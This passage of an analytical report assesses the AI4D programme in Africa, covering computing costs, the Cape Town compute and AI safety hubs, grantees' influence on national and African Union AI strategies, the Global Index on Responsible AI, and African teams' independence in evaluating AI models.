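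Zindi's members are not a representative sample of African AI researchers. Some may be students and hobbyists who need only a laptop, while scientists with a university cluster have less reason to join. The analysis also records what people used, not what they needed. On the other hand, the 5 per cent includes people with very little computing power. Most of those who paid for it could afford only about USD 1,000 a month, enough for two hours a day on an A100, an older Nvidia chip. The figure is good evidence that few Zindi members have regular use of a GPU, but not that 95 per cent of African researchers lack the computing power they need.

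### Owned machines, shared centres and credits

Researchers can get computing power from machines their institution owns, from a centre that several institutions share, or from credits, which are prepaid time on a technology company's machines.

| | Cost | Control | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owned machines | High at the start, then power, repairs and technicians | The institution decides who uses them | Several years, though they soon lose value |
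| Shared centre | Members or donors spread the cost over more users | The host and its partners set the rules | As long as someone pays to run and renew it |
| Company credits | Free or discounted, with no building to run | The company decides which chips are available and when | Often a few months for heavy users |

Tsado and Lee calculate that USD 1 million of credits would give ten start-ups five hours a day each on an A100 for two years. The same money spent on machines in Africa would give 15 start-ups ten hours a day each for five years. Credits therefore cost about USD 27 an hour, more than seven times the USD 3.65 for owned machines.

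The true gap is probably smaller. Another figure in the post, USD 1,000 a month for two hours a day, implies a price of about USD 17 an hour, which would cut the ratio to less than five. The post does not itemise the cost of power, cooling or staff, and Alliance4ai has an interest in the outcome because it has worked on plans for local machines. Any donor who can rent the same chip for less than USD 3.65 an hour would get more from credits. Owned machines save money only if people keep them busy, since an idle GPU costs nearly as much as one in use.

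Computing credits suit a short project or a first experiment, but a doctoral student needs computing for years. A university that runs its own machines also trains technicians and has more control over its computing. That control matters particularly to researchers who test a company's models and would rather not depend on that company for computing time.

South African researchers have two further options for computing power. Moyo (2026) reports in *Local AI cloud project puts over 400 Nvidia GPUs to work* that three companies are setting up a commercial cloud service in the country. *A Finnish supercomputer could help close South Africa's AI computing gap* (van Rooyen, 2026) reports that Finland has offered to help researchers use its Lumi supercomputer. The commercial service keeps the data in South Africa. With Lumi, researchers could use a far larger machine than a university can buy,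 but on terms set in Europe.

### The Compute Hub at the University of Cape Town

On 16 February 2026, the UK government announced a shared AI4D centre, the Compute Hub at the University of Cape Town, in partnership with Canada. The £58 million in the announcement covers all of AI4D, and the government gave no separate figure for the hub.

UCT (2026) calls the project the African Compute Initiative. In March it aimed to have the machines running within 12 months, with about 100 active users in the first year and 300 at five or more institutions by the end of the third. AI4D's laboratories elsewhere in Africa will have access. People with unreliable internet connections will be able to prepare work offline, send it when they are connected and collect the results later. Even 300 users would be fewer than 3 per cent of the number in Tsado and Lee's analysis, so the hub can do much more for AI4D's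 own researchers than for access to computing across Africa.

The university already has experience hosting ilifu, a research cloud for astronomy and bioinformatics with more than 600 active users, and the new cluster will run on the same software. The university plans to hire four more technical staff. Solar panels should produce 220 to 240 megawatt-hours a year, an average of about 26 kilowatts, enough to run only two or three large GPU servers around the clock.

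The design was still undecided in May 2026, when researchers and funders met in Cape Town. Thwani (2026), in *African Compute Initiative's inception workshop advances shared vision for AI infrastructure*, reports that they preferred getting a reliable system soon to getting the fastest possible one. Rob Simmonds, who helps run ilifu, warned that a cluster loses value fastest in its first 18 months. If the machines sit unused for half a year for lack of cabling or staff, researchers lose a good part of the machines' most useful life.

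The participants also discussed how to share the machines fairly. Georgina Rakotonirainy, a statistician at the university, pointed out that equal shares, equal waiting times and equal access for institutions can conflict. If every researcher gets the same number of hours, Cape Town will use most of the total because it has the most researchers on site. If every institution gets the same number, one student in Mali could have as much time as a whole department in Cape Town. IDRC and FCDO are funding a separate research project through the Mozilla Foundation to study who gets access and what keeps others out.

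AI4D's present funding ends in March 2029, about two years after the cluster is due to open. UCT hopes to pay for later upkeep through its normal replacement of computers, partnerships with research networks and fees from companies. However, selling computing time to companies would leave less for students.

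## Whether funded research changes AI policy

AI4D also pays researchers to help African governments write AI policies. Several grantees worked on national strategies, and one co-led the drafting of the African Union's strategy. It is much harder to show that the policies would have been different without them, and few of the policies have yet led to enforceable laws.

### How a policy hub works

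A policy hub is an organisation that AI4D pays to study AI policy in its region and take the results to governments. When IDRC and Sida advertised the first grants, they planned to fund two organisations, one English-speaking and one French-speaking, that would "inform and influence" national policies. They ended up with three, which IDRC's *Meet the AI4D Africa partners leading policy research* introduces:

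- Research ICT Africa, a think tank in South Africa, covers the south of the continent.
- The Centre for Intellectual Property and Information Technology Law (CIPIT), at Strathmore University in Kenya, covers the east.
- Niyel, an advocacy firm in Senegal, covers the west and centre.

An early AI4D project, *Mapping policy and capacity for artificial intelligence for development in Africa*, covered digital identity schemes, video surveillance and the AI workforce. CIPIT found that women make up only 29 per cent of that workforce. Ministers can do little with such a finding until someone turns it into a proposal, such as scholarships for women, so the hubs also write short briefs and meet officials. Niyel, for instance, explains to French-speaking governments what they could gain or lose from an AI policy.

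Researchers have more influence on a drafting committee than they do by writing a policy brief, because committee members choose the wording. Nigeria's communications minister appointed Fola Adeleke to the committee that developed the country's AI strategy, according to the Global Center on AI Governance's *Annual Report 2024* (2025). Adeleke co-founded the Global Center, a South African think tank that receives AI4D money. He and two colleagues also joined the working group on South Africa's strategy, and he chairs the part on trust and regulation.

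Grantees also train the officials who will apply a policy. Adeleke taught policy analysts at Nigeria's information technology agency, and a one-week course at the University of Pretoria had 50 participants from 20 African countries, including data protection commissioners. Once a government has adopted a strategy, grantees can help carry it out. FCDO reports that they have done so in Senegal, Benin and Ghana. At that stage they depend heavily on the government, because think tanks cannot pass laws or hire inspectors.

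Access to policymakers can make a hub less willing to criticise them. If a think tank publicly attacks a ministry's surveillance system, the ministry may not invite it to join the next drafting committee. Company funding raises a similar problem. Google commissioned the Global Center to write a training toolkit for African data protection authorities, which regulate how Google and other companies use personal data. The toolkit may be excellent, but the officials who use it should know that Google paid for it.

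### The Observatory and the African Union's development agency

AI4D set up the African Observatory on Responsible AI to study how AI affects the continent and to give Africans more say in global debates. Rachel Adams first led it at Research ICT Africa. In 2024 she and Adeleke founded the Global Center on AI Governance, which now runs both the Observatory and the Global Index on Responsible AI. IDRC and FCDO fund both projects, according to the center's *Annual Report 2025/2026* (2026).

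In one of the Observatory's studies, about two-thirds of the 3,095 South Africans interviewed had a very limited grasp of what "AI" means. This is useful to a government planning a public consultation, because most people would need the term explained before they could comment on a draft policy.

The African Union Development Agency, AUDA-NEPAD, can reach governments that would not engage with a think tank. IDRC funded the agency to write a model AI policy that countries could adapt, and the agency has since held roundtables with officials and assessed what individual countries need.

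Several grantees may approach the same ministry, so AI4D gave the Observatory another grant to work with Niyel on coordinating the hubs. This should prevent contradictory advice. It also means a small group, many of whom know one another, advises a large number of governments. If they share a mistaken view about how to regulate AI, it could appear in several strategies at once.

### Eleven policies and 67 requests for expertise

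FCDO gave AI4D's policy work an A++ for the year to March 2025, a higher mark than the programme received overall. The programme met or exceeded all six targets.

| What AI4D counted | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Policymakers taking part in research | 20 | 66 |
| Publications for policymakers | 9 | 13 |
| Engagements with senior policymakers | 22 | 22 |
| Events | 10 | 27 |
| Requests for African institutions' expertise, including citations | 20 | 67 |
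| New policies or regulations "informed" by AI4D evidence | 11 | 11 |

FCDO credits grantees with contributing to the national strategies of Senegal, Ghana, Nigeria, Kenya, Uganda and South Africa, and to the African Union's Continental AI Strategy. If all seven are among the eleven policies, the other four are unnamed. FCDO says in one place that grantees helped with drafting and in another that officials "consulted" them, which could mean a single meeting. "Informed" could also cover anything from a whole chapter to one statistic.

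The count of 67 requests has the same weakness, because a footnote in a government report counts as much as an invitation to draft a law. Some of the other totals include work from outside Africa. FCDO's example of a publication for policymakers is a Spanish-language paper by a Latin American hub on regulating AI in health care.

During the year, FCDO and IDRC moved the last two measures in the table from "outcomes" to "outputs". Aid agencies use "output" for what a grant delivers and "outcome" for a change the donor hopes will follow. FCDO justified the move by pointing to how much AI4D's money had contributed. That makes sense for requests for expertise, but governments decide whether to adopt a new regulation, so no grantee can promise one.

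### Contributing to a policy and causing it

Researchers contribute to a policy if their work helped produce it, but they change it only if the policy would have been different, later or absent without them. Ten advisers can all contribute to a strategy without any one of them changing it, because the other nine would have given the same advice. But a single memo can change a clause that nobody else had thought about.

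An evaluator can't observe what a government would have done without the grant, but can look for signs that the research influenced policy. A passage that first appears in a draft policy just after a research team proposed it is good evidence, especially if nobody had proposed it before. Praise from an official who gains nothing from the grant is stronger evidence than the grantee's own account. The evaluator should also ask who else was offering advice, because a government with several other willing advisers would probably have managed without the funded team.

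### Ghana's strategy

The Responsible AI Lab at KNUST became involved early, bringing together experts to discuss the ethics of AI in March 2022, two months after the university announced the lab's founding grant. National consultations followed in 2025. The cabinet approved Ghana's national AI strategy in February 2026, and President John Dramani Mahama launched it on 24 April (Ministry of Communication, Digital Technology and Innovations, *Ghana launches National AI Strategy to drive digital transformation and economic growth*, 2026).

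KNUST puts itself "at the centre of the national effort" and credits the laboratory with shaping the strategy's ideas, but the university has an obvious interest in saying this. Better evidence is that the president named the laboratory at the launch as one of five contributors, alongside the ministry, the UK High Commission, GIZ and the United Nations (GhanaWeb, 2026). However, GIZ helped to found the laboratory, and FCDO's office in Ghana pays for some of its policy work, so three of the five have financial ties to one another.

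The laboratory's involvement in the discussions is easier to show than any influence of its research on the strategy's text. Kponyo, the laboratory's director, worked on the strategy and announced plans for an independent Responsible AI Authority and a national AI office, according to Modern Ghana's *President unveils 270m National AI Strategy*. The authority's name resembles the laboratory's, but "responsible AI" was already a common phrase among donors and governments. The plans for a national computing centre and for GhanaChat, an AI assistant for civil servants, do not obviously come from the laboratory's research on crops, medical scans and accents.

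Ghana would probably have adopted an AI strategy anyway. The ministry wanted one, and Britain, Germany and the UN were all helping. UNESCO was also assessing the country's readiness for AI, and discussed its findings with the ministry and others three weeks before the launch (Ghana Chamber of Telecommunications, *Ghana to Launch National AI Strategy on April 24*, 2026).

The laboratory is more likely to have affected the strategy's content and who helped write it. Without a Ghanaian team, the government might have relied more on foreign consultants, who would have left when their contract ended. Kponyo and his colleagues are still in Kumasi and can press ministers to keep their promises. An evaluator could find out whether the laboratory changed any particular decision by comparing successive drafts with its submissions and interviewing the civil servants who chose between them.

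### The African Union's Continental AI Strategy

The African Union's Executive Council adopted the continental AI strategy in Accra in July 2024. The OECD's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026) gives the strategy's implementation period as 2025 to 2030. The strategy is non-binding guidance for member states.

IDRC's funding was connected to the African Union's AI strategy in two ways. AUDA-NEPAD wrote a white paper and roadmap with IDRC's support, and IDRC's *Towards an Africa-wide strategy for artificial intelligence* reports that these called for a continent-wide strategy. Adams, whose Observatory IDRC was funding, then became co-lead drafter of the strategy. The Global Center on AI Governance dates her appointment to August 2024, a month after the strategy was adopted, but August is probably when the African Union published the text.

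The text of the African Union's continental AI strategy contains only slight evidence that funded research influenced it. The list of abbreviations in the *Draft Continental AI Strategy* (2024) includes AI4D and IDRC, so the drafters knew of the programme. But the list also includes GIZ and the International Telecommunication Union, and listing an organisation does not show that anyone used its research. The adopted version, the *Continental AI Strategy* (2024), thanks UNESCO for technical support and acknowledges experts from member states, regional bodies and the union's own institutions.

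The case for influence is still stronger here than in Ghana, because someone with AI4D funding helped write the text, and an IDRC-supported paper had already argued for a strategy. But the African Union would probably have produced a strategy without IDRC. It had its own working group on AI, chaired by Egypt, and UNESCO was ready to help. *The African Union's Continental AI Strategy*, by Akana and King'ori, also describes consultations held before the council's vote on what Africa needed from AI. One guess is that, without IDRC, the strategy would have come later or borrowed more from UNESCO.

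Whatever AI4D contributed to the continental strategy came mostly from its first phase, which Canada and Sweden funded. FCDO lists the strategy among the policies that grantees helped to draft in "this year alone", meaning the first year of AI4D's second phase. But that phase began on 15 April 2024, and the draft that the African Union circulated for validation is dated 9 May. British funding could hardly have shaped the draft in 24 days.

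### Strategies, budgets and laws

*State of AI Policy in Africa 2025* (Shehu and Onunwa, 2025) scored twenty countries out of 24 on twelve criteria, including budgets, laws and monitoring. More than half the countries had published or drafted an AI strategy by October 2025, but only a few had given it a budget, legal force or a system for tracking progress. The table shows the four countries that scored 19 or 20, along with Nigeria.

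| Country | Money | Law | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt | No clear budget lines | No binding AI law | Targets for one, three and five years |
| Ethiopia | About USD 7.7 million for its AI institute in the 2025 budget | Data protection law, but no AI law | Weakly defined |
| Kenya | About USD 1.1 billion promised by 2030 | AI bill still in draft | No clear reporting system |
| Mauritius | 25 million rupees for AI in public services | Rules on automated financial advice only | Underdeveloped |
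| Nigeria | No dedicated funding | No legal backing for the strategy | No measurable oversight |

Kenya's and Ethiopia's figures are not directly comparable, because Kenya's total is a promise that runs to 2030 and is mainly for infrastructure, while Ethiopia's is an allocation in a single year's budget. According to an opinion article on Citi Newsroom, Ghana has since promised USD 250 million for its computing centre, more than twelve times the USD 20 million it promised for carrying out its strategy in the short and medium term.

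Countries earn points for attracting foreign investment as well as for governing AI. For Ethiopia, Shehu and Onunwa cite a planned bitcoin mining and AI data centre. A country could therefore improve its score without protecting anyone from a faulty or abusive system.

Shehu and Onunwa count 35 African countries with data protection laws, but they found few with rules specific to AI or with regulators who could examine an algorithm. A data protection law can stop a company from using medical records without permission, but it may help less when an AI system wrongly refuses someone a loan using data the bank holds legally.

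Egypt and Ethiopia scored highest, but FCDO does not credit grantees with helping to draft either country's strategy. Mauritius published its first strategy in 2018, before AI4D existed. Governments can evidently draft strategies without the programme, although it may still have helped elsewhere.

A more recent study of African and European cooperation, supported by France's development agency, AFD, also found that implementation was the main challenge, even as strategies became more common. Ghana will be a good test of implementation. Its government has promised to set up a Responsible AI Authority within the first year of its strategy. A law giving the authority powers, along with money to hire inspectors, would be a bigger achievement than another strategy.

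AI4D gives its policy hubs credit when a government adopts a policy, although the hubs cannot make a parliament act. None of the programme's policy measures covers what happens a year later. A hub with limited staff therefore has a reason to move on to the next country's strategy instead of helping the last country hire a regulator.

### The Global Index as a measure of success

AI4D judges its effect on policy by counting the countries in Africa and Asia that improve their score on the Global Index on Responsible AI. The index's second edition, published in July 2026, gives each of 135 countries a score out of 100, according to the Global Center on AI Governance's *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People*. The score covers each country's policies and how far it carries them out, the work of civil society, and conditions that make good governance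 easier. The topics range from workers' rights to governments' own use of AI. A local expert in each country collected evidence for the period from November 2023 to September 2025.

Africa averages 22 points in the index, the lowest of any region, against 35 worldwide. Only Nigeria, Egypt, Kenya, Ghana, Benin and Morocco, out of 39 African countries in the index, scored above the world average. Le360's *Africa’s AI ambitions outpace regulation, new global index warns* (2026) reports that 79.5 per cent of the indicators for African countries have no legal framework, and that fully binding law covers only 4.68 per cent. The Global Center's own summary is compatible with these figures, reporting that 21 per cent of existing policy frameworks are legally enforceable.

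Nigeria came first in Africa on the Responsible AI Index, with 45.93 points. It rose 42 places to 38th in the world, which its communications minister attributed to deliberate government effort, according to allAfrica's *Nigeria Ranks First in Africa, 38th Globally in Responsible AI Index* (2026). Nigeria's ranking looks encouraging for AI4D, since a grantee sat on the committee for the country's strategy. Kenya and Ghana, where grantees also helped, did well too. Assuming the index covers all six countries on FCDO's list, three of them beat the world average, compared with three of the 33 other African countries it covers.

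This pattern does not show that the grants worked, because AI4D may have chosen partners in countries that already had active governments and strong universities. Senegal, Uganda and South Africa also had AI4D's help, but none of them is on the list of countries above the world average.

Another problem is the producer's ties to its funder and to countries it scores. AI4D's *Global Index on Responsible AI* calls the index "independent", but AI4D funds it, and Adams leads the project. The Global Center also receives AI4D money for the Observatory and an AI safety hub. Its staff have helped write strategies in Nigeria and South Africa, countries that the index then scores. *Global Index on Responsible AI 2024* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2024) lists KNUST and Research ICT Africa among the partners on the first edition, so other AI4D grantees that advise governments have also worked on the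 index.

None of this means that anyone has adjusted a score. The Global Center published poor results for Africa and reported cases of unacceptably risky AI in Kenya, Ghana and Uganda, where AI4D is active. A more likely bias is that people who advise governments to adopt certain policies will design an index that rewards those policies. A government that follows their advice will then score well whether or not the advice was good.

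Similar overlaps affect the evidence that governments use the index. The Global Center on AI Governance notes that nine of UNESCO's AI readiness assessments cite the index, but UNESCO had appointed the Observatory's team to lead the assessments in those nine countries. Kenya's draft strategy, which uses index data, is better evidence because the Kenyan government was free to ignore the index.

The two editions are also hard to compare. The first edition covered 19 topics in three groups. The Global Center revised the framework for the second edition after consulting regional experts, and arranged the indicators in five groups. The number of African countries covered fell from 41 to 39. Part of Nigeria's rise could therefore come from the new method. Rescoring the 2024 evidence under the 2026 rules would show how much.

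Even with identical methods, counting the countries that improve is a very easy test to pass, because any gain counts, however small. If nothing had changed in Africa and the scores had only varied at random, about half the countries would still have gone up. In fact, policies are spreading almost everywhere. Between the editions, the average number of index topics covered by a country's policies rose from 2.5 to 4.7 in the Global South and from 8.2 to 11.1 in richer countries, so the gap grew from 5.7 topics to 6.4. AI4D could therefore report many improved scores while African countries fell further behind richer ones.

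A fairer estimate would subtract the general trend:

effect of AI4D = average change where AI4D works − average change in similar countries where it does not

If scores rose by eight points in AI4D's countries and by six in the others, the programme's estimated effect would be two points. This assumes that scores in both groups would have changed by the same amount without AI4D, which is doubtful if it picks countries that are already improving. Comparing the groups' score trends from before the programme would help test this assumption, but the index began only in 2024, four years after AI4D.

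FCDO expected to report a positive result from the index in its 2026/27 review. The figures will miss some recent events. Ghana's cabinet, for example, approved its strategy five months after the evidence period ended, though the index also gives credit for drafts. AI4D could make the measure more demanding by counting only countries that put a policy into practice, and by asking an organisation it doesn't fund to check the scores.

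Lawyers Hub's *Bridging the Gap* (2026) announces a second index, the Africa AI Governance Index, which 97 fellows helped to research in all 54 African states. If later editions of both indexes showed the same countries improving, AI4D could be more confident that the improvement was real, but it would still have to work out how much of it was due to its grants.

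## Whether the programmes build AI safety research

AI4D began funding work labelled AI safety in 2025, when IDRC and FCDO set up an AI safety hub at the University of Cape Town. How much of the research they fund counts as safety research depends on how the term is defined. Many African researchers, and the agencies that fund them, include work on discrimination, election manipulation and job losses. Others prioritise the risk that the most advanced AI models could cause a catastrophe.

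### What counts as AI safety

People who favour the broad definition start from the harm that AI already does. Orembo (2026), in *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms*, separates model risks, such as helping someone build a weapon, from deployment risks, which depend on who uses a system and where. A credit-scoring system may shut out street traders because they have no formal income records. If the courts are slow and the data protection authority is weak, the traders have nobody to appeal to, so the system does more harm than it would where institutions are stronger. Orembo also cites a UN scientific panel's report that machine translation has rendered "antibiotics" as "insecticides". Even thorough testing for catastrophic dangers could miss that mistake if nobody tested the model in the language concerned.

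Supporters of the broad definition also believe that the field has neglected such harms. *UCT leads global conversation on AI safety* (Julius, 2025) reports that Jonathan Shock, the mathematician who co-leads the Cape Town hub, complained that much of the world's safety work had dealt with existential risks (threats to humanity's survival) and far less of it with disinformation, surveillance and jobs in African societies. *Whose Safety?* (2026) reports that the AI safety literature contains no attempts to address racism against Black people.

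Some of these harms are well documented. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI banned the accounts of a self-described youth organisation that had used ChatGPT to write comments about Ghana's presidential election. This is evidence that the organisation tried to influence voters, but not that it changed any votes.

*Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa*, a Brookings Institution brief by Wiaterek, Abungu and Okolo (2025), gives more weight to catastrophe. It warns that advanced AI could devastate populations, or even cause human extinction, long before it delivers its promised benefits. Extinction can't be corrected afterwards, as an unfair credit score can, so work to prevent it has to be done beforehand. The brief also notes that African leaders seem to have paid more attention to bias than to other dangers.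 Research ICT Africa's *African perspectives are missing from AI safety* reports a similar argument about biological misuse from Darlington Akogo of minoHealth AI, who studied whether an AI agent could help to design toxic substances and warned that waiting for an attack might leave no time to respond.

Africans therefore take both positions, and some take both at once. Chinasa Okolo co-wrote the Brookings brief and gave the keynote at the Cape Town launch, where she criticised mainstream AI safety for excluding the experience of the Global South. According to *Toward Collective Action* (2026), Digital Watch's summary of a panel discussion, Kenya's technology envoy Philip Thigo has called threats to democracy, social harmony and human agency the real existential risks for Africa, while accepting that some scientists should study rogue AI. Using "existential" in this way hides part of the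 disagreement, because a country can lose its democracy and later recover it.

Much of the dispute depends on how likely a catastrophe is and whether researchers in Africa could help to prevent one. These researchers have little influence over how foreign companies train models, but they know far more than those companies about how a welfare system in Kampala treats its users. This favours using the broad definition to decide where African researchers can achieve most. However, a donor could then spend its whole safety budget on present harms and leave nobody on the continent studying advanced models. Governments already have similar priorities. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (2026), an analysis of African AI policies, found that they put development first and that their coverage of safety is uneven, fairly shallow and mostly about near-term problems.

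The definition also changes what counts as safety funding. IDRC's *African Growth and AI Network* describes a grant of CAD 1,697,000 over four years for research on how AI affects jobs, productivity and inequality. Segun and colleagues treat labour market disruption as a safety risk, so by their definition this is a large safety grant. Someone concerned mainly with catastrophe would see it as useful economics research that adds nothing to safety research.

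The word "evaluation" is just as ambiguous. IDRC, with FCDO, Community Jameel and Google.org, is paying more than CAD 5 million for an AI Evidence Alliance, which IDRC's *AI4D expands to address safety, peace, security and social impact of AI* presents as a way to advance AI evaluation. The alliance will study which AI tools improve people's lives and who benefits. A safety researcher who evaluates a model usually wants to know what it can do and what harm it might cause. Donors need both kinds of study, because a farm advice service could raise yields and still give dangerous answers about pesticides. Through the alliance, Google.org, the philanthropic arm of a company that makes AI tools, is also helping to pay for research on whether such tools work.

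### The African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security

The Cape Town hub opened on 28 September 2025 with a three-year plan to do research, train people and influence policy. IDRC describes it as AI4D's first laboratory dedicated to policy and governance, but did not give the size of the grant when announcing it. Shock, who directs the university's AI Initiative, leads the hub with Rachel Adams of the Global Center on AI Governance. The hub's partners include Masakhane and the Deep Learning Indaba, so it can reach researchers well beyond Cape Town.

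Most of the hub's training was still being planned when the hub described it. UCT AI Initiative's *About the Hub* lists research places for 15 honours students (a fourth year of study in South Africa), four master's students and one doctoral student. The planned courses include one on technical AI safety in the mathematics department and one on AI diplomacy for African policymakers. The hub also plans workshops on red-teaming, in which people try to make an AI system misbehave so that its developers can fix the fault. One doctoral student will not relieve the shortage of supervisors. The free courses the hub intends to write for AI4D's other laboratories could matter more, because a few lecturers in each country could then teach the subject to their own students.

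The research has started with the ways AI harms women and girls. The hub is meeting with community organisations to classify these harms and build a register of them, according to the Global Center on AI Governance. Such a register could meet a need. Okolo told the panel that databases of AI incidents cover Africa so poorly that a search for "Africa" brings up entries about African Americans, Digital Watch reports. A regulator who wants to act against fake sexual images, for example, could more easily persuade a minister with a hundred recorded cases than with three newspaper stories.

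This work differs from the hub's stated purpose. AI4D's *Launch of the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security* (2025) defines AI safety as technical work to make systems reliable, and AI security as the defence of those systems against malicious attack, whereas a register of harms is closer to social science. The UCT AI Initiative reports that in 2026 the hub also advertised a master's fellowship, running until 2028, on mapping AI harms and gaps in governance. The hub's known output by late 2026 is therefore mostly a launch, research in progress and new student places, which is reasonable for an institution just over a year old. Published results from the red-teaming workshops would be better evidence that it can also do technical work. The shared computing cluster planned at the same university should make that work easier, since the hub could run models that anyone can download.

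### An agenda for African AI safety

A month before the hub opened, many of the people behind it published a programme for the whole continent. Segun and colleagues covered risks from deliberate misuse, faults in AI systems and wider changes to society. They reported that only 26.8 per cent of the African states measured showed any concrete activity on AI's safety, accuracy or reliability.

That percentage equals 11 of 41 countries, and the first edition of the Global Index on Responsible AI covered 41 African countries, so the figure probably comes from the index. If so, the evidence predates the index's release in 2024, and several countries may have acted since. A government could also meet the standard of "any concrete activity" with a guideline that mentions accuracy, without ever having tested an AI system. The share of African states able to check a model themselves is therefore probably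 much smaller than 26.8 per cent.

Segun and colleagues make five proposals:

- policies that put first the human rights of the people most vulnerable to AI's social and economic harms;
- an African AI Safety Institute;
- public education about AI;
- an early warning system, with tests in more than 25 African languages;
- a yearly African Union forum on AI safety and security.

The language tests would be the easiest of these to check, because anyone could count the languages and see whether developers used the results. The institute would do more, but it would need a host, a larger budget and an agreement with companies about access to their models.

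The agenda is closely tied to AI4D. Its 25 authors include Adams and Shock; Jerry John Kponyo and Tegawendé Bissyandé, who direct the AI4D laboratories in Ghana and Burkina Faso; researchers at two of the programme's policy hubs; and Matthew Smith, who works for IDRC. AI4D's website lists the paper by Segun and colleagues as an output of its African Observatory on Responsible AI. A funder's employee and its grantees helped to write proposals that the funder might pay for and the grantees might carry out. The proposals may still be right, and these are some of the people who know the subject best. But donors should not cite the paper as independent proof of demand for a programme they already run.

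### Other funders and a regional task force

Philanthropists who worry about advanced AI also fund research in Cape Town. The Cooperative AI Foundation, which supports research on how AI systems can work together without harmful conflict, funded a fellowship there with the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The non-profit AI Safety South Africa ran it with the university's AI Initiative, and the cloud company Lambda supplied computing power, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close*. According to Manifund's *Fund a Fellow for the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship*, the organisers had money for only six fellows, which they considered too few for the fellows to gain much from one another.

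Shock co-leads the hub and is also one of the fellowship's university affiliates. A Cape Town student interested in safety can therefore look to aid agencies to fund research on social harms and to philanthropists to fund technical work on AI agents. Having both makes the university less dependent on one funder's definition of safety, although all of these funders are foreign. The International Science Council (2026) reports that Kenya also gets most of its money for AI research from foreign grants and multinational companies.

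The ILINA Program, which supports African researchers working on AI safety and governance, is another group outside AI4D's network of university laboratories. The Brookings brief names it, Action Lab Africa and the MIND Institute at the University of the Witwatersrand in Johannesburg as a base that a regional body could build on. Groups like these can specialise in advanced AI without meeting an aid programme's targets for policies or health applications. However, they lack a public university's steady supply of students and salaried lecturers unless they work with a university, as the Cape Town fellowship did.

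Wiaterek and colleagues want the Africa AI Council to bring such expertise together. Smart Africa, an alliance of 40 countries, initiated the council, and a summit in Kigali endorsed it in April 2025. The council would first convene a temporary working group to agree a regional position and speak for Africa abroad. It would then create a permanent task force to check that AI systems in use meet safety standards and to help countries set up their own units. Few governments could afford their own team of specialists, and a shared team could start sooner. Orembo proposes a regional institute under the African Union for much the same reason.

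The brief does not specify where the task force would sit or how much autonomy it would have. Both matter because the council's main purpose is to promote AI industries, and its members might not welcome a finding that a popular product is unsafe. A joint body would also have to decide which countries' problems to address first, since election disinformation may be the most urgent risk in one country and medical translation in another. Smaller initiatives have started without a regional agreement. Omelo reports in *Africa seeks control of AI safety as Eswatini launches standards centre* that Eswatini's new centre aims to protect consumers and make African businesses less dependent on outside assessments.

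### Twelve African evaluation projects

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on whether African researchers can test AI for themselves. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues searched academic databases, policy reports and public software repositories for African evaluation projects between November 2022 and December 2025. They found more than 200 sources, examined 47 closely and kept 12 projects that evaluated something identifiable, concerned African languages, users or institutions, and had enough documentation to analyse. Ten tested models or benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks). The other two were a Kenyan critique of an American medical benchmark and a Rwandan-led review of AI in African universities.

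For each project, Adan and colleagues asked who controlled the design (what to test, what counts as harm and how to score the answers) and who controlled the infrastructure (the computers, data, money and access to models). Suppose a team in Uganda controls the design of a test: it writes questions in Luganda about medicines and decides which answers are dangerous. If the team can put those questions to a model only with free credits from the company that made the model, the company controls the infrastructure and could end the test by ending the credits.

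Three researchers classified every project separately and then settled their differences by discussion. They found three patterns.

| Pattern | Projects | Control of design | Control of infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extractive collaboration | 4 | Outsiders, or shared | Outsiders |
| Dependent innovation | 5 | African researchers | Outsiders, or none used |
| Constrained independence | 3 | African researchers | African researchers, wholly or partly |

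A Spanish study of ultrasound scans is an example of extractive collaboration. Hospitals in Malawi, Egypt, Uganda, Ghana and Algeria supplied scans from 120 patients, and the paper credits ten co-authors from African institutions with collecting images. Researchers in Spain designed the model and did the analysis. They needed only one ordinary graphics card, so a shortage of computers cannot explain why the African partners had no part in the design or analysis.

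In dependent innovation, Africans choose the research questions but rely on others for the means to study them. Members of Masakhane made the Uhura benchmark by translating English tests of science knowledge and truthfulness into six African languages. They used it to test models from OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI provided free credits and employed several of the co-authors. The team published its results independently, but it could see only the models' answers, not their internal workings, and the companies could have withdrawn access.

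Sunbird AI in Uganda had more control. It used a grant from the Hewlett Foundation to study how much recorded speech a system needs to recognise Kinyarwanda and Kikuyu. The experiments took about 20 hours on high-end graphics processors. Renting these for that long would cost a few hundred dollars at the rates Tsado and Lee give. In the SAfriSenti project, South African universities labelled more than 115,000 tweets in five languages as positive, negative or neutral in tone. They had no outside funding and used their own computers, some paid cloud services and volunteers.

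Adan and colleagues rated only Sunbird and SAfriSenti as highly independent. Teams that controlled only the design scored "partial" at most. This is partly because the study's definition of independence includes being able to run and repeat a test, which nobody can do without infrastructure. The cases still show what African teams managed with the resources they had.

The two high-scoring projects did not study AI safety; Sunbird studied speech recognition and SAfriSenti studied the tone of tweets. Among the three projects that Adan and colleagues class as safety testing, African participants had partial independence in one, minimal independence in another and none in the third. Their sample therefore contains no case in which an African team had a high degree of independence in testing the safety of an advanced model.

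All twelve projects ran on temporary resources. Developers keep changing their models, so a result from one year may be wrong the next, and tests need repeating. That takes permanent staff, reliable computers and a mandate lasting several years, and none of the projects documents having all three. Adan and colleagues conclude that project grants can pay for good individual tests but are poorly suited to maintaining testing capacity. They recommend long-term funding for institutions, with dedicated computing and control over priorities.

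AI4D's design only partly meets that recommendation. The Cape Town hub can keep its salaried lecturers when the three-year plan ends, but a safety team that lost its computing funding in the fourth year could no longer check new models.

### Why grants score higher than company credits

Adan and colleagues count a team as controlling its infrastructure if it controls the resources for the funded period and no provider can withdraw them at will. By this rule, a philanthropic grant gives a team full control, while free credits give only partial control. The distinction matters most when the provider also made the model under test, because researchers who publish embarrassing results about that model may worry about their next application for credits. The Hewlett Foundation has no model to protect, and a team with cash can change suppliers.

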